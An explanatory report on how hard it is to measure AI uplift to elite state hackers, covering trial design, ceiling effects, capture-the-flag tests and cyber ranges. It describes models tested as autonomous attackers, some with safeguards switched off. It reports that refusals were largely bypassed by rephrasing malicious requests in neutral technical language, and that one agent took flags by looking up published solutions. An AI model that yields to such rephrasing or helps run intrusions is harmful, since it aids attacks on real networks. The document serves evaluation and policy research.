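# Why AI Uplift to Elite State Cyber Operators Is Hard to Measure

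## What uplift to an elite operator means and how it is tested

Uplift is the difference that access to an AI model makes to what a person or team achieves. AI developers, government institutes and research organisations try to measure it in cybersecurity because a model that writes and debugs software well may also help someone break into a computer network. Most published measurements cover beginners or people with moderate skill, and almost none cover elite state operators, the members of the few government teams that can run long, covert operations against well-defended targets.

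### Defining uplift

Take one kind of operator, one task and one way of scoring the result, such as the chance of getting into a given network within a month. Uplift is then the expected result with AI minus the expected result without it:

uplift(g) = E[result for an operator of kind g with AI] − E[result for an operator of kind g without AI]

E stands for the expected value, the average over many attempts, because any single attempt may succeed or fail by luck. The second term is hard to obtain for an elite team. "Without AI" means that the team loses only the model and keeps its own software, its stock of unpublished flaws and its experienced colleagues.

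Not all organisations use the word this way. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, count any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, uses the term for bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI, when it uses the term at all, has used it for changes between one model version and the next. Readers comparing two uplift figures should therefore check that both measure the same kind of difference.

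An average uplift across operators of mixed skill can misrepresent the uplift to elite operators. In a hypothetical trial of 90 novices and 10 elite operators, suppose AI raises the novices' success rate from 10% to 40% and the elite operators' from 70% to 72%. The overall rate rises from 16% to about 43%, a gain of 27 points, although the elite operators gained only 2. The average can also hide a large elite gain. If the novices gain nothing and the elite operators go from 50% to 80%, the overall rate rises by 3 points, which most readers would take for no effect. Separating the results afterwards doesn't help much, because with five elite operators in each half of the trial, one person's success or failure shifts that group's rate by 20 points.

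For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines* requires researchers to name their skill subgroups in advance and recruit enough people to detect a difference between them. A ratio can also mislead. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that, with biological weapons, states may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high base, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms because they have specialist staff and advanced infrastructure. The same reasoning applies fairly well to hacking.

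### Capability and throughput

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes capability uplift from throughput uplift. Capability uplift lets someone do what they previously could not. For an elite team, that might mean finding a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's vendor and therefore unpatched) in a product where its researchers had found none in two years. Throughput uplift lets someone do the same things faster or against more targets. A team with enough staff for ten intrusions at once might run thirty if a model sorted the stolen documents.

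A test that measures only success rates can miss gains in speed. If a team succeeds at a task 95% of the time with or without AI, its success rate shows no uplift, even if AI cuts the work from six weeks to two.

The limited evidence on skilled attackers suggests that AI mainly increases their throughput. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the AI of early 2025 mainly improved attackers' speed and scale, though they tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which later models far surpass. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that AI will expand what states can do with cyber operations chiefly by easing their shortage of expert staff. No one has measured this predicted effect, but the argument suggests that the two kinds of uplift are hard to separate for elite operators. If a project needs more expert-years than an agency has, the agency can't do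 it in practice, but enough extra speed would make it feasible.

### Who the elite operators are

"Elite" needs a more precise definition than reputation provides. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five levels of "operational capacity" (OC) to describe who might try to steal an AI model, and the scale works equally well for attackers in general. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted the definitions.

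| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
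| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

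Elite state operators run OC5 operations and the stronger OC4 ones. The scale grades operations, so one agency can operate at several levels depending on how much effort it spends on a target. According to the definitions, the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Throughput uplift for these operators could therefore mean more of the operations that states now have to ration.

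What elite operators can do without AI, the baseline for measuring uplift, is also poorly known. The experts RAND interviewed agreed far less about which methods were feasible for OC4 and OC5 attackers than for weaker ones. Many national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### The kinds of test

The easiest test to run is a question set, in which evaluators ask a model exam-style questions and count the right answers. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Amazon's assessment of one of its own models, includes public question sets on types of software flaw, secure coding and network forensics, scored on a single response per question. These sets test only the model's knowledge, without a human operator, and elite operators presumably know most of the answers already.

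Capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) are self-contained hacking puzzles in which the solver must find and exploit a weakness to recover a hidden string, the "flag". Amazon tested Nova Premier on 40 public challenges. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished ones, so that the model could not have seen the answers in training. It solved 11, including 4 of the 28 medium challenges and 1 of the 12 hard ones.

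CTFs also normally test the model alone, even when their scores refer to human experts. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* grades cyber tasks by the experience a person would need. By that measure, models went from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to some that typically require ten or more years of experience in 2025. UK AISI also estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long an expert would take, that a model completes 80% of the time. Its illustrative estimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 16 minutes, based on a narrow set of tasks and a cap on how much text the model may process. UK AISI acknowledges that the cap leads to underestimates of what models can do. These measures use human experts only to rate task difficulty and don't test what an expert could do with the model.

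A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attacker has to get in, move between machines and reach an objective. It comes closer to a real operation because the steps depend on one another. Evaluators mostly test models alone on the range, although a human team could use the same range with or without AI.

An uplift trial compares people randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so that on average the groups differ only in their access to it. *Hacking with AI*, from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, describes a very small precursor without random assignment. In June 2023, four participants, three of whom had never written code, played hacking games with the help of either ChatGPT or Google Search. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the main cyber trial so far. It ran at RAND for UK AISI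 between September 2025 and January 2026, with 157 participants below expert level and models that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

On the easiest of three attack chains, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technically experienced participants. Among those who finished, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and the technical group 1.4 times faster. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI, so the trial was unlikely to detect a gain there. The smaller gain for experienced participants does not establish that elite uplift is near zero, because the trial set out to study lower-skilled attackers and other data show the opposite pattern. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a competition in which the training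 company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI with 958 human-only teams and found sizeable gains for experienced groups and weaker results for less-skilled ones. The teams were not randomly assigned, and those using AI may have differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot overturn the trial, but it is enough reason not to extrapolate the trial's results to elite operators.

Trial results also go out of date quickly. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's software agent, running models from early 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions and a little human help when a process hung. Earlier participants, using chatbots from August 2025, had eight hours and mostly failed the harder challenges.

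This result also shows when a model-only score is informative about uplift. A novice who can hand the whole job to an agent will do at least as well as the agent alone, so the agent's score is a lower bound on the novice's performance with AI. For an elite operator who can already do the task, the same score sets no useful bound, and the gain depends on how well the operator and the model work together. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, with confidence intervals, in the documents released with a model. Those scores would make the difference visible.

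Expert red-teaming comes closest to testing elite operators. Evaluators ask experienced security professionals to use the model as an attacker would and judge how much it helps. Amazon combined its automated tests with expert studies of this general kind. Red-teaming usually has no control arm, so the experts have to estimate how the work would have gone without AI.

### Why a capability score is not a risk estimate

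Even if all these tests were excellent, a high score would not show how much danger a large language model (LLM) adds, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. An ordinary risk assessment identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and what the consequences will be. Someone who builds a benchmark picks a hazard, and the score supplies part of the frequency estimate by measuring how reliably the model does the job. The rest of the frequency depends on whether attackers adopt the tool, which depends on things like cost, scale, ease of use and the risk of detection. The consequences depend on who adopts it, whether the method is new and whether it enables attackers who could not have carried out the attack before.

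Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or access. Language models write fluent phishing emails, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group saw attacks drop sharply when a provider of free web domains closed. They infer that writing the emails probably had not been holding attackers back, though they allow that attackers may have been slow to adopt the models.

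Lukošiūtė and Swanda then applied the approach to AI hacking assistants, using 100 requests based on documented attacker techniques. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with at least 90% of the requests and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. They rated the risk as only moderate, because the help sped up known techniques, did not cut costs dramatically and was of little use to complete beginners.

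Those models are now old, and the finding by Sperisen and colleagues undercuts the reassurance about beginners. But a test score is still different from a risk, and for elite operators it can mislead in either direction. A model may pass a hard test and add nothing because the team already has a better tool, or score modestly and add a good deal because the team can check its output and has the infrastructure to use what is sound. Lukošiūtė and Swanda ask evaluators to measure what attackers can do without AI, including with the tools they already have, which is the missing baseline for calculating uplift.

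They also consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so broad testing is useful as an early warning. They grant that any risk framework will leave things out, but reply that researchers with limited time still have to choose what to examine. This seems right, but an early warning that a model can now do expert work is still useful, as long as no one treats it as a measure of how much experts have improved.

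### The decisions that depend on the figure

DFRLab separated the question of whether AI improves sophisticated attackers from the question of whether it widens the pool of attackers, and the two call for different policies. Answering the second does little to answer the first. Companies refer to help for experts in the thresholds of their safety policies, and US Executive Order 14409 has the director of the National Security Agency judge models against a classified cyber threshold. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) advise governments to set up a decision-making process before the capabilities and their timing are clear, which is sensible because measuring uplift to elite operators may take a long time.

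Releasing a model is the hardest decision to reverse, especially when the developer publishes its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and anyone can copy them. Withholding a model does little to stop elite teams if they gain almost nothing from it, and it deprives defenders of the model. If elite teams gain a lot, very few users could cause the harm, and counting misuse among the general public would not reveal it.

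Restricting access to a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, narrows the question to whether a state team could still use it, either as an approved user or through a stolen account, and how much the team would gain before anyone noticed. Throughput matters more here than the success rate on one puzzle, because usage limits directly constrain throughput.

Safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, do hinder users somewhat. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts. Skilled users can probably avoid much of this. When Lukošiūtė and Swanda stated the malicious purpose openly, the models complied with 64% to 81% of requests, and when they asked for the same kinds of help in neutral technical language, the models complied with 90% to 99%. Refusals help against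 an elite team only by reducing its uplift, so a developer who does not know the uplift cannot judge how much they help.

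## Why skilled people leave a test little room to show a gain

Someone who already solves a task almost every time can't improve much on it, even with better tools. Test designers call this the ceiling effect, and it is the most basic reason ordinary tests reveal little about elite operators. The floor effect also hides gains, because the task is so hard that nearly everyone fails with or without help. Cyber evaluators have run into both effects, and they now also face models that solve the whole task without a person.

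### The ceiling effect in numbers

Exam designers often use a logistic model, which puts a person's skill and a task's difficulty on one scale and converts the gap between them into a chance of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(skill − difficulty)))

When skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Each extra unit of skill multiplies the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) by about 2.7. How far the percentage moves depends on where the person started. Suppose, for the sake of the example, that AI adds exactly one unit of skill to everyone:

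| Person | Skill minus difficulty | Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | +3 | 95.3% | 98.2% | About 570 |
| Novice | −0.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | About 62 |
| Beginner far out of their depth | −4 | 1.8% | 4.7% | About 570 |

The last column gives the size of trial that would probably detect the gain, using the standard approximation for comparing two success rates, p₁ without AI and p₂ with it:

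people per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real gain (the trial's "power"). Because the formula divides by the square of the gain, small gains take many people to detect. The expert's gain is about an eighth of the novice's, which alone would raise the number of people roughly seventyfold. Scores near 100% vary less from person to person, which brings the increase down to about ninefold. Even with 570 experts in each arm, the result would depend on about 27 failures without AI and 10 with it.

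Few trials are anywhere near that size. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies of how AI affects human performance. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Split evenly between two arms, 110 participants would put 55 in each, slightly fewer than the example requires for the novice and about a tenth of what it requires for the expert. Trials of experts can be smaller still. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 Anthropic trial on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks that divided 30 experts among three arms and found no significant uplift. With ten people per arm, a trial would probably detect only a gain of around 50 points or more.

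The small gain in the expert's row is accurate for that task, because someone who already succeeds 95% of the time has little left to gain from AI there. But on a harder task, matched to the expert's own level, the same extra unit of skill would raise the success rate from 50% to 73%, and about 66 people in each arm would be enough to detect the increase.

A small gain on each step can also matter a lot when a job has many steps. Suppose an operation needs twenty steps in a row, each as easy for the expert as the task in the table, and any failure ends it. At a 95.3% success rate per step, the whole operation succeeds about 38% of the time, and at 98.2% it succeeds about 70%. Real operators can usually retry a failed step, so the true difference would probably be smaller. Still, a trial that tested one step at a time with a hundred experts would very likely find no significant uplift and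 miss the 32-point gain in the success rate of the whole operation.

The example assumes that everyone gains one unit of skill. An expert may gain less because they already know the information the model would provide, or more because they can spot its mistakes and ask better questions. The example shows only that equal gains in skill can produce very unequal gains in score, so we can't tell from score gains alone who benefited most.

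### The RAND trial

This problem affects how to read the trial of 157 people that Aguirre and colleagues ran at RAND for UK AISI. Some of the technical participants had a background in cybersecurity. The three attack chains covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

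The gains of 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants came from the easiest chain. Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, which is a floor effect. Those participants were in the same position as the beginner in the table, and a trial would have needed hundreds of people in each arm to distinguish a real gain from none. The failures are therefore weak evidence about whether the chatbots helped.

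The size of the trial also largely explains why most of the differences on the easiest chain were not statistically significant. Each arm had about 78 people before any division by skill. Assuming novices without AI complete the chain 40% of the time, a trial would need about 117 novices in each arm to detect an 18-point gain reliably. Assuming technical participants without AI complete it 70% of the time, detecting a 5-point gain would take about 1,250 of them in each arm.

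Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger gain among novices may reflect "skill-levelling", a pattern in other studies where AI helps the weakest performers most. This may well be right, but the ceiling effect could produce the same pattern. Suppose the novices went from 40% to 58% and the technical participants from 90% to 95%. The gains are 18 and 5 points, but in the logistic model both groups gained about three quarters of a unit of skill. If the technical participants instead went from 70% to 75%, they gained only a quarter of a unit, and the novices did benefit more. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how often each group succeeded without AI, so a study that reports a difference in points also needs to report the control arm's completion rates.

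Better evidence for skill-levelling is that novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. AI seems to have given people some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to keep going, and it did less to improve their work throughout the chain. An experienced attacker needs neither, so that part of the novices' gain probably would not carry over to an elite team. Too few participants reached the later stages to show what a 2025 chatbot could do for an expert there.

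The finding about early questions also suggests that scoring the steps people complete, as well as the final result, would partly remedy the floor effect. Several of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommended this for long tasks. *Script Kiddie Uplift* used it with 38 novices on eight tasks, after experts had checked that each task's steps were feasible. Over 101 attempts, the participants with code assistance got nearly one step further on average. Counting steps reveals gains that a pass-or-fail score would miss, but it can mislead because it treats every step as equally valuable. In the RAND trial, gains on early questions did not take people to the end of the harder chains. Counting steps also can't show a gain for an expert who already completes every step.

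### When the model solves the task alone

RAND's June 2026 retest revealed a different ceiling. Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, with prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and the agent solved every one of the trial's challenges in under an hour.

If RAND repeated the original trial with this agent, almost everyone in the AI group could hand over the task and finish. Their scores would measure the agent's ability rather than their own. The uplift for novices and experts would then have to equal 100% minus their success rates without AI. Using the rates in the worked example, the novice would gain 62 points and the expert 5. The trial would find that novices gain most even if experts gained a great deal on work that the agent couldn't do alone.

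In experiments outside cybersecurity, people's scores move towards the model's own score when they use AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5% of biology questions correctly with ordinary internet access and over 17% with a language model, a gain of roughly 1.4 units on the logistic scale. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78. Novices with AI often scored close to the model working alone and sometimes scored higher, so people can still add something. This tendency would presumably be weaker for experts, who can tell when the model has gone wrong. But an expert who trusted a less capable model too much could score worse than they would alone.

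Most of the newest cyber results come from models working alone. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards switched off, broke into UK AISI's simulated company network in every completed run. UK AISI noted that a person steering the agent might improve the results, but it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. UK AISI's narrow test suite also leaves little room to show a gain. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that two earlier models succeeded on nearly all of the suite's longest tasks. Without a cap on how much text each model could process, success rates would have been too high for UK AISI to estimate a time horizon reliably.

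The two RAND studies also show how hard it is to keep evidence from human trials up to date. Sperisen and colleagues could run new models on old challenges for a few dollars, whereas a new human trial needs new recruits. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that this often makes direct comparison across model versions infeasible. Model updates can even undermine a single trial while it is running. One practitioner planning a cyber study saw a model begin to refuse many more requests after an unannounced update, and the team could no longer get the earlier version.

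Someone who has never used generative AI may show little uplift in a test because they don't know how to work with it, and might do far better after six months of practice. An elite team could spend those months building the model into its own software, so a trial that gives experts a few hours with an unfamiliar tool would probably underestimate how much it can help them.

In machine-only tests, Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on a target. This is a realistic danger for organisations that only partly clean up after an intrusion. In a test, though, it makes the second model look faster and cheaper than it would be on a fresh machine, so evaluators need to reset the targets between runs.

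### Why finishing times mislead

People who always succeed at a task can still finish it sooner, so speed might show a gain that success rates miss. In the RAND trial, the speed-ups were 2.2 times for novices and 1.4 times for technical participants, but they were not statistically significant and compared only the people who finished.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but access to AI can change who finishes, so the finishers in one group may be a different mix of people from the finishers in the other. Comparing only the finishers can therefore bias the result in either direction. The table below gives two invented trials with 100 people in each group and an eight-hour limit.

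| | Finishers without AI | Finishers with AI | Average time of finishers, without and with AI | Average time of all 100, counting unfinished attempts as 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps | 20 people in 2 hours | 20 people in 1 hour, 30 more in 6 hours | 2.0 and 4.0 hours | 6.8 and 6.0 hours |
| AI hinders | 20 people in 2 hours, 30 in 6 hours | 20 people in 2 hours | 4.4 and 2.0 hours | 6.2 and 6.8 hours |

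In the first trial, AI halves the time of the strongest people and lets thirty others finish who would have failed without it. These thirty are slow, so the average finisher looks twice as slow with AI. In the second trial, AI speeds nobody up, and thirty people give up after the model keeps refusing their requests. Only the quick people finish, so finishers appear to be 2.2 times faster with AI. Including everyone in the average, whether or not they finished, makes both results point in the right direction.

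The RAND figures probably resemble the first trial more than the second. AI raised the novices' completion rate on the easiest chain, so some who finished with it would otherwise have failed. They were probably among the slower finishers, in which case 2.2 understates the effect. But half of the participants with AI met refusals, which may have discouraged some of them, and very few people finished the harder chains. The figures reasonably suggest that AI saves time, but they are not a reliable estimate of how much.

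Industry statistics call for the same caution. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that the median solve in its competitions came 1,564 minutes after the start in 2024 and 827 minutes after the start in 2026. These figures leave out failed attempts. Hack The Box also warns that practitioners did not all become 47% more skilled, partly because the mix of challenges changed between the years.

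### Measuring time properly

A better analysis includes the people who did not finish. If someone has not finished after eight hours, their finishing time is unknown but longer than eight hours. Medical researchers have long used methods for this kind of data, because many patients are still alive when a study ends. Evaluators can compare the share of each group that has finished by each hour, or average everyone's time, counting the full time limit for those who did not finish, as in the last column of the table.

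Measuring completion time could greatly reduce the number of experts a trial needs. If nearly all of them finish and about two thirds take between half and twice the typical time, a trial under the same statistical conditions as before would need only about 16 experts in each arm to detect a halving of the time, and about 68 to detect work that was 1.4 times faster. The expert case in the first table, which used success rates alone, needed 570.

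Measuring time doesn't avoid the floor effect if almost nobody finishes, as on RAND's harder chains, because nearly everyone then gets the same time, eight hours. Hours spent on a test also may not correspond to anything an elite team cares about. A covert team may spend much of an operation waiting for the right moment, and may work slowly on purpose to avoid attention, so AI that halves the time needed to write a program might barely change the operation's length. For such a team, hours of expert work are a better measure than calendar days, and a trial can record both.

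### Cost

Cost still distinguishes results when success rates no longer do. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have a perfect record on UK AISI's simulated network, but Help Net Security reports that the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Cost per success also accounts for failures if evaluators divide total spending, including spending on failed attempts, by the number of successes.

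*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) proposes replacing a single ranking with several combinations of cost and success, each reported with its spending limit, available tools and scoring rule. This makes sense when assessing attackers, because a model that solves a problem for $500 but fails at $50 could be useful to a state and not to a hobbyist.

Elite operators, however, are more likely to be limited by the time of a few specialists than by model fees. Hundreds of dollars are trivial for a team that may have millions, so a model ten times cheaper would not change what it could afford. Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing measurement on bottleneck tasks, where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. For an elite team, this means identifying the specialists whose limited time slows its operations and measuring how many of their hours AI saves. Outsiders mostly don't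 know enough about how the team works to do this.

### Detection by defenders

Elite operators work hard to stay hidden, but on most tests an attacker can set off every alarm and still get full marks. Evaluators could instead record whether defenders notice the intrusion and how long they take. This would leave room to show gains that success rates miss, because a team that always gets in may still get caught some of the time.

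Current results provide almost no evidence on whether AI can evade active defenders. UK AISI's simulated network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff to investigate alerts. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, cautions that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, but note that these are much more complex and expensive and that their results depend on the defenders' skill.

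Recording only whether an intrusion is detected also brings back the ceiling. If an elite team already avoids detection 95% of the time, AI can add at most 5 points, and confirming a gain that small would take hundreds of runs. Time until detection leaves more room to show a gain. Evaluators can analyse it like finishing times, treating an intrusion that nobody has found by the end of the exercise as an unfinished task. They would also have to decide whether the defenders get AI, because an attacker's advantage over defenders without it may disappear against defenders who have it.

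### The number of targets handled

The measure closest to throughput uplift is the number of targets a team completes in a fixed time. Evaluators give each team more targets than it could finish, so no team can reach the maximum score.

The choice of measure can change which teams appear to gain most from AI. Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest of November 2025 was a non-randomised comparison of AI-assisted and human-only teams, which had three days to attempt 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams across all participants and 1.69 times among the top 5%, which suggests that weaker teams gained more. SecurityBrief UK's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that, in the same contest, the number of tasks AI teams completed in the same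 time was up to 1.4 times higher overall and up to 4.1 times higher among elite teams, which suggests the opposite.

Part of the disagreement arises because a team that solves 60% of the challenges can raise its solve rate only to 100%, a factor of 1.67, while its speed has no such limit. The phrase "up to" also calls for caution, because it may describe the best case and not the typical one. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* also presents the 4.1 as a gain in speed, while SecurityBrief UK calls it a gain in output, which is not always the same.

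Whichever measure is right, the best human team still solved more challenges in total than the best AI team. The AI advantage was largest on challenges of medium difficulty and shrank on the hardest, which presumably resemble elite operators' work more closely.

Even a count of targets reaches a ceiling when the list is too short. In Hack The Box's competitions, 2 teams completed every challenge in 2024, 3 did so in 2025 and 15 in 2026, although the number and mix of challenges changed. Those 15 teams can't be ranked by how much they solved. A longer list would fix that, but the count would still weigh every target equally. A state may want one ministry's network more than a hundred easier ones, yet a team that used AI to break into thirty small companies and made no progress on the ministry would score well.

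## What happens when the tests are made harder

If a test is too easy to show how much experts gain from AI, evaluators can build a harder one. They have built several since 2024, and AI models working alone have since scored well on most of them, in one case by the end of the year the test was built. Hardly anyone has measured how well skilled people perform on the same tests, with or without the models.

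### Hacking challenges

Cybench, a public set of challenges from past hacking competitions, became a common test for AI models. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of a 93% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 with one attempt per challenge. It also cites a benchmark study in which success rates on competition-style challenges rose from 6% to over 75% within twenty months.

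Public challenges are also weak tests because people publish the solutions. In one of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' own experiments, an AI agent collected 19 of 27 flags on a Hack The Box practice network, but it had looked up published solutions for some of them, and only 14 were legitimate.

UK AISI rates the hardest of its own CTFs as expert level. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at these tasks. SecurityWeek reported that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra then achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks.

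FrontierCyber, from the AI security company Irregular, has held out better. It asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The Elite level leaves plenty of room for improvement, but its floor effect makes two models that differ widely on the other levels look identical. The difficulty labels also don't match the models' results very well, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. A challenge labelled "Elite" may therefore not be the kind that an elite human team finds hardest, and the only way to find out is to have people attempt it.

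### From single challenges to whole networks

Cyber ranges were the next step up. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that a range should resemble the systems evaluators care about and have a layout complicated enough that an agent must backtrack and reuse what it learned elsewhere in the network. Ranges seem to measure something that CTFs miss. An open-weight model that UK AISI tested in 2026 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Claude Opus 4.5 on ranges.

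"The Last Ones" is a UK AISI cyber range with 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of a whole company network. UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. It got stuck in the IT part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

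UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* followed in May with results for a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. That checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts give a rough estimate at best. If the two Mythos Preview checkpoints were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The new success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real. Performance was still rising when the models reached their limit on how much text they could process, so the scores are better read as minimums.

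UK AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones. It did not deliberately plant a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, excluding a run that an infrastructure fault cut short. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

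The range went from impossible to fully solved between one OpenAI generation and the next, so its success rates can't register any later improvement.

The setup may explain some of the result. Help Net Security reports that a router error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, and that UK AISI turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation. UK AISI plans to fix the router error and test models from both outside and inside the network. But the corrected version may not remain a useful test for long, because the models found attack routes that the designers had not planted.

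### Adding defenders

An elite operation usually has to get past human defenders. UK AISI said in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models. It planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but Zero Energy still had no security staff.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added AI defenders. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had an hour to collect 30 flags from a simulated network of 30 machines while other agents running on the same model defended the network.

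| Defence | Flags the attacker took | Cost of the defending agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 | None |
| One agent on one machine, in three different positions | 18 to 21 of 30 | $1.85 to $2.30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 30 | $63 |
| One agent with administrator rights over all machines | 0 of 30 | $1.31 |

The same attacker on the same network could fail completely or be unaffected, depending on how the evaluators arranged the defence. The two perfect defences also had an unrealistic advantage, because the defending agents blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. That keeps attackers out but also stops the organisation from working, so a fair test would deduct points for it.

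A different simulated company network, with about 20 machines, produced a less one-sided result. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker moved three times more slowly and took over 45% fewer machines. A smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, yet the attacker still took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence. Detection helped little because the smaller model did not follow up properly, for example by changing stolen passwords.

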